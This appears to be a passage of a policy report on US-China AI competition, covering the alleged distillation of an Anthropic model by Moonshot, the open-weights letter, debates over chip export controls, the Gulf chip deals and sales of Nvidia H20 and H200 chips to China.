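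On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's most capable model while building K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said within hours that sanctions and trade blocklisting were possible. "Open source is not open season on American IP," he wrote, as quoted in the newsletter article *The Model That Rattled Wall Street* (2026).

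A company in Anthropic's position pays for research and failed experiments as well as the final training run. A rival that trains on its model's answers can get some of the benefit for far less. If the rival then gives the weights away, other companies can sell access to the new model for little more than it costs to run, and the original developer will struggle to compete on price. Investors would have less reason to fund the next frontier model, and Krishnan's policy of letting American companies race ahead depends on that investment.

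Whether this amounts to theft depends a lot on how the rival got the answers. Distillation copies a model's outputs without taking its weights, and DeepSeek invited people to distil R1. The complaint is about distilling without permission, which can be hard to prove, as in the earlier dispute over V3 and OpenAI's answers. Quinn mentioned in the July interview that Moonshot might have distilled an American model, but Krishnan did not address this.

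### The open letter

Two days after Kratsios's accusation, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter against restricting open models in his first post on X. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz. By August, Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 250, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Newcomer reported that over 200 startups and investors had separately formed a "Little Tech Alliance" and written to the administration to oppose a ban on Chinese models.

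The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They reply that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need equally capable models. They also argue that outsiders can find and fix more flaws in a model they can examine, and that relying on a few closed models means one breach or failure can do great damage.

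They call distillation an ordinary technique and ask for targeted action against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". That seems compatible with sanctions on Moonshot if Kratsios's information is accurate, but not with a general ban on Chinese models.

Many of the signatories stand to gain from open models. Forlini points out that people who run open models need Nvidia's chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend on Nvidia less. Replit, which sells a coding service based on other companies' models, told her that Chinese competition would "apply some price pressure". OpenAI has less to gain because it earns its money from closed models, but Forlini suggests it was worried about the government deciding which models companies may offer. Anthropic, which didn't sign, also sells closed models and is the company Moonshot allegedly copied. In *Open models, narrow interests,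 hard questions*, Artzi (2026) called the whole discussion "extremely opportunistic".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless opposed a ban as protectionist and ineffective. He preferred tighter limits on chip exports, action against distillation and stronger safety tests for all models, open or closed. He disagreed with the letter about security and thought it "at least as likely" that wide access would help attackers more than defenders.

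Amodei has the stronger argument, or at least the letter does not refute him. The letter mainly compares open models to open-source software, where people find a flaw, publish a fix and install it. But nobody can make an attacker install a safer version of a model. The Hugging Face incident is a good example of an open model helping a defender, but one example can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

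A ban on American use of K3 would do little about this danger, since attackers would keep their copies. Holding back an American open model no more capable than K3 would also do little, because attackers already have K3. But Krishnan wants the United States to win on open models, which would require an American company to release weights more capable than any now public. Nobody could take those weights back, which matters most when a model is more capable than what attackers already have.

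## Whether R1 showed that chip export controls fail

Unlike model weights, AI chips are physical goods, and the United States can limit who buys them. It had limited China's access for more than two years when R1 came out, so some people took R1 as proof that the controls didn't work. On 29 January, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might even be speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers who can't get enough chips learn to use them more efficiently. The next day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) called it shortsighted to conclude from this efficiency that the controls were futile.

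Krishnan doesn't appear to have concluded from R1 that chip export controls fail. In an interview on 19 May 2025, he said R1 had shown that America's lead was narrower than it looked, according to the summary in TBPN Digest's *Sriram Krishnan (White House AI Adviser) breaks down the US-UAE AI acceleration* (2025). Two days later he defended keeping advanced chips out of China. In July 2026 he recalled the R1 briefing just after complaining that Biden's policies kept American technology from allies, but he did not use R1 to argue against controls on China.

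### The rules and DeepSeek's chips

The 2022 controls were meant to stop Nvidia selling China its best AI chips, the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which complied with the rules but came very close to the originals in performance, as Ball (2025) explains in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*. The government closed this gap in October 2023. These are the main Nvidia chips in the dispute:

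| Chip | What it is | Sales to China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | The chip American labs commonly used when R1 came out | Illegal since its release |
| H800 | A version of the H100 for China | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | A weaker chip, better at running models than training them | Legal when DeepSeek trained R1; restricted in 2025, then allowed again from July |
| H200 | A stronger chip of the H100's generation | Trump announced approval in December 2025 |
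| Blackwell | The generation after that | Still off limits in September 2025 |

DeepSeek says it used H800s to train V3. By then US rules had barred new H800 sales for about a year, but DeepSeek could keep using any it already had. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought DeepSeek's H800s had probably shipped before the ban. So R1 mostly tested rules that the government had since tightened.

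R1 is not evidence about whether the diffusion rule would have worked. The Commerce Department issued the rule on 15 January 2025, five days before R1's release, and companies would not have had to comply until 15 May.

Some people suspected that DeepSeek also had H100s, which it could only have obtained through smuggling. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, reported that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. Amodei cited the figure but said nobody could be certain it was true. In April 2025 a House committee on China put the number at 60,000 or more and said DeepSeek might have evaded the controls, according to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025). The committee also relied on SemiAnalysis, so its figure isn't independent confirmation. The committee's leaders asked Nvidia about customers in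 11 Asian countries that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, singling out Malaysia and Singapore. Nvidia replied that it followed the government's directions "to the letter".

The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) found no technical evidence of evasion. The researchers could not confirm that DeepSeek had used 2,048 H800s, but they calculated that DeepSeek's training methods could reach the reported efficiency on those chips. They also warned that it is hard to infer from a finished model what hardware it was trained on.

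DeepSeek may well have owned some smuggled H100s, but it did not need them to train V3 or R1. An earlier paper from the same university, *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), said DeepSeek had got its hardware through gaps and lags in the controls. The 2022 rules failed in that respect, but that is as much a reason to write better rules as to abandon export controls. The House committee wanted stricter rules and rewards for people who report violations, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

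### How surprising the efficiency was

Amodei argued that V3's low cost was roughly what anyone following the industry should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 worse than the best American models of a year earlier, by a margin equivalent to another twofold difference in cost, so it should have cost about an eighth as much as they did. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", so on these figures V3 was on trend at best.

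Fist (2025), of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, reached much the same conclusion in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, given to the House Science Committee that April, but his figures are more favorable to DeepSeek. He treated V3 as equal to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had finished training about eight months earlier, and estimated that V3 cost about a tenth as much as equivalent American models. If costs fall fourfold each year, they fall by a factor of only 2.5 in eight months, so on these numbers V3 was about four times cheaper than the trend predicts. That seems a real achievement, though its size depends on whether V3 was as good as Sonnet. Amodei, whose company makes Sonnet, said V3 was much worse at real-world programming.

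Chips would still matter after a large gain in efficiency. If a new method halves the cost of training, a company with $100 million to spend will usually still spend $100 million and get a better model. DeepSeek had also published its methods, so American companies could use them on their larger stocks of chips.

Fist quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the company's problem had never been funding but "the embargo on high-end chips". ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* reports his estimate that DeepSeek needed twice the computing power for the same results, and that getting less out of its data doubled this to four times. This describes a gap in technique more than in chip numbers, but a company that needs more compute for each result suffers more from a shortage.

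Amodei's account doesn't fit this very well. He wrote that DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than American companies, and that the controls were not the main reason it had innovated. If he was right, the controls had little effect on DeepSeek by January 2025, whereas if Liang was right, they had already affected it considerably, and shortages may have forced it to economise, as Brookings argued. The case for the controls therefore rests mainly on what they would do later.

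### What the controls could achieve

Ball answered "a decisive no" when asked whether R1 showed that the controls had failed, though he disliked parts of them, especially the diffusion rule. He thought the controls were never likely to stop one Chinese company from reaching a particular benchmark score. The method for training a reasoning model is an idea, and governments can't stop people from having ideas. A company can also save compute by distilling someone else's model.

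Ball argued that the controls might stop China from building a large computing industry. A country gets most of the economic and military benefit of AI from running models for millions of people, which takes far more chips than one training run. Reasoning models add to the demand because writing out the reasoning for each answer takes extra compute. Ball expected later reasoning models to need much more compute than o1.

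Amodei made a similar point about training, arguing that companies in early 2025 spent so little on the reinforcement-learning stage that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore catch up at the same time if they had good base models. He expected spending on this stage to rise to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions, at which point the number of chips a company had would matter again.

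He also thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027 and require millions of chips. If China got that many chips too, he feared it could put more talent and money into military uses of AI and eventually take the lead. If China did not get them, America and its allies might turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one, since AI can help build better AI.

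He thought smuggling would not be enough. He valued DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each, so a million would cost around $20 billion. Traders can hide $1 billion of business, but he thought $10 billion would be hard to hide.

Controls also take time to work. Companies can train for years on chips they bought before a ban, and the ban hurts more as those chips fall behind new ones. Blackwell chips had only just begun to reach American data centres in January 2025, and Ball thought the gap between the two countries could widen as the chips spread.

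The American lead has not clearly grown, since Chinese models were about as far behind in 2026 as in earlier years. Amodei predicted that the period in which several companies could make good reasoning models would end quickly, but Chinese companies have kept making them. These results count against the more ambitious forecasts for export controls, but not necessarily against the controls themselves. Without them, China might have caught up completely, and distillation or smuggled chips may partly explain how it kept pace.

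### The diffusion rule and the Gulf deals

Krishnan objected mainly to restrictions on other countries. He said the diffusion rule had created "GPU haves and GPU have-nots" (GPUs are the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI). He told Law Disrupted that ambassadors from allied countries at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 were angry that America wouldn't sell them things a teenager in America could get.

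The administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have relegated dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Krishnan's 2026 account credits Trump with lifting restrictions on allies in his first few weeks, which is too early to match this withdrawal. Older rules still covered chip exports to more than 40 countries, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

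Ball had worried that the diffusion rule would push countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) towards Chinese hardware, but Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had urged the government to keep and strengthen the rule because it would curb smuggling. A country that can't buy American chips may buy Chinese ones, but the more chips America exports, the harder they are to track.

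The Gulf deals were the administration's first big attempt to manage this. In May 2025 it was considering letting the UAE buy more than a million of Nvidia's leading chips, according to Fortune's *US Mulls Letting UAE Buy Over a Million Leading Nvidia Chips* (2025). Krishnan described the terms in his 19 May interview:

- For every megawatt of data-centre capacity a Gulf country built abroad, it would fund a megawatt in the United States.
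- American companies would run and maintain the vast majority of the chips.
- Inspectors would verify where the chips were, and access controls would keep out remote users from countries of concern.

He compared the strategy to Microsoft Windows and Office. Once a country has bought American chips, tuned its models to them and built applications on those models, switching to a Chinese supplier becomes very expensive. He also said that Huawei, the Chinese technology company that also makes AI chips, had got ahead in 5G mobile networks, but that America was starting in front this time.

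A group of Democratic senators called the agreements a "breathtaking rollback" of export controls, The Cipher Brief reported, and some Republicans were also worried. In March 2026, David Sacks dismissed the claim that selling a chip to the UAE was like selling it to China, Combs (2026) reported in *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*.

The terms address the two obvious risks, that someone moves the chips to China or that Chinese companies use them remotely, but they depend on enforcement. In June 2025 it was still unclear whether the terms would bind governments or only individual companies, according to TBPN Digest's *National security advisor Divyansh Kaushik on AI diffusion to the Gulf* (2025).

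### From refusing China to selling to it

Krishnan was much more cautious about China itself in May 2025. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had just called the controls a "failure" and warned that American companies would lose the Chinese market to Huawei. Huang wanted the half of the world's AI developers who live in China to build on American technology. Transport Topics' *Trump Team Resists Nvidia, Upholds AI Export Curbs to China* quotes Krishnan's reply that there was "bipartisan and broad concern" about what could happen to chips once they were inside China. The administration had recently restricted even the H20, which led Nvidia to write off $5.5 billion.

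Officials changed their minds in July and told Nvidia it could resume sales of lower-end chips. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said this would keep China from speeding up its own chip development, as Pan (2025) reported in *White House Adviser Defends Nvidia Chip Sales to China Amid Bipartisan Skepticism*.

By September Krishnan was defending the sales. Whitford (2025) reports in *Sending AI chips to China gives US key market share* that he gave a "very simple" reason at the Politico summit on the 16th: the sales would raise America's share of the AI market. He stressed that China was getting only older chips, and not many of them. For comparison, he said Elon Musk planned to have a million Blackwell chips running by early 2026.

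The next day he added that Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead, which gives Huawei more money to design better chips. But at the same Axios event, Amodei argued that even older American chips help Chinese companies build better models, which then compete with American models around the world.

Krishnan's two points are hard to reconcile. If the United States sells China too few chips to help Chinese AI much, the sales probably won't hurt Huawei much either. Selling enough to take a large share of Huawei's business would also give Chinese labs a lot more compute. Axios noticed another inconsistency in the government taking a cut of Nvidia's sales to China, which left Nvidia with less money for its research.

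The argument also assumed that China would buy. Around the time of Krishnan's remarks, Beijing told its technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips.

### The H200 decision

Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* reports that some White House officials saw the H20's failure in China as a win for Chinese chipmakers, so they looked for something more attractive to offer. On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), he had concluded that this was less risky because Huawei already offered AI systems that performed comparably. Officials had considered everything from selling China nothing to flooding its market in order to overwhelm Huawei.

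Within days, Sacks said China had worked out the strategy and was "rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval* reported that Beijing was considering up to $70 billion in support for its own chip industry.

The administration went ahead anyway, and in January 2026 it published rules that required a US laboratory to test the chips and capped exports at half the number sold in America, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Officials had earlier said too few H200s would go to China to matter, as Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global* reported. But half of American sales is not a small number if Beijing ever lets its companies buy freely.

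Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House committee that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. A Republican bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would require the government to notify Congress before approving such exports, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, an advocacy group.

### How many chips China can make

Whether Krishnan was right about Huawei depends a lot on how many chips it can produce. Divyansh Kaushik, a national security adviser, gave a low estimate in June 2025. He said the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made about 2.9 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside chips) for Huawei before the controls tightened, enough for 900,000 to a million of its Ascend AI chips. Huawei could not replace this large stock from Taiwan. Kaushik put yields at about 20%, meaning four in five chips are faulty, and thought the technology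 was seven years behind Nvidia's.

This need not contradict the White House's view that Huawei's systems were comparable to Nvidia's. A system links many chips, so Huawei can make up for weaker chips by using more of them and more electricity, but this uses up its limited supply of chips faster. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues in CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire* that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. Gregory Allen of CSIS was more worried. In *DeepSeek*, his testimony at the same hearing as Fist's, he pointed to Huawei's chip gains as a sign of China's growing strength.

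If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales take little revenue from it and mostly add to China's total compute. Kaushik's figures and Liang's complaints about the embargo suggest this was the case in 2024 and 2025. Krishnan's argument would be stronger once Huawei could make more chips than Chinese companies wanted. Beijing seems to agree with him that Huawei's future sales matter, since it has discouraged Chinese companies from buying American chips they could have used immediately. But that policy also means the United States can't take those sales from Huawei just by offering China better chips.
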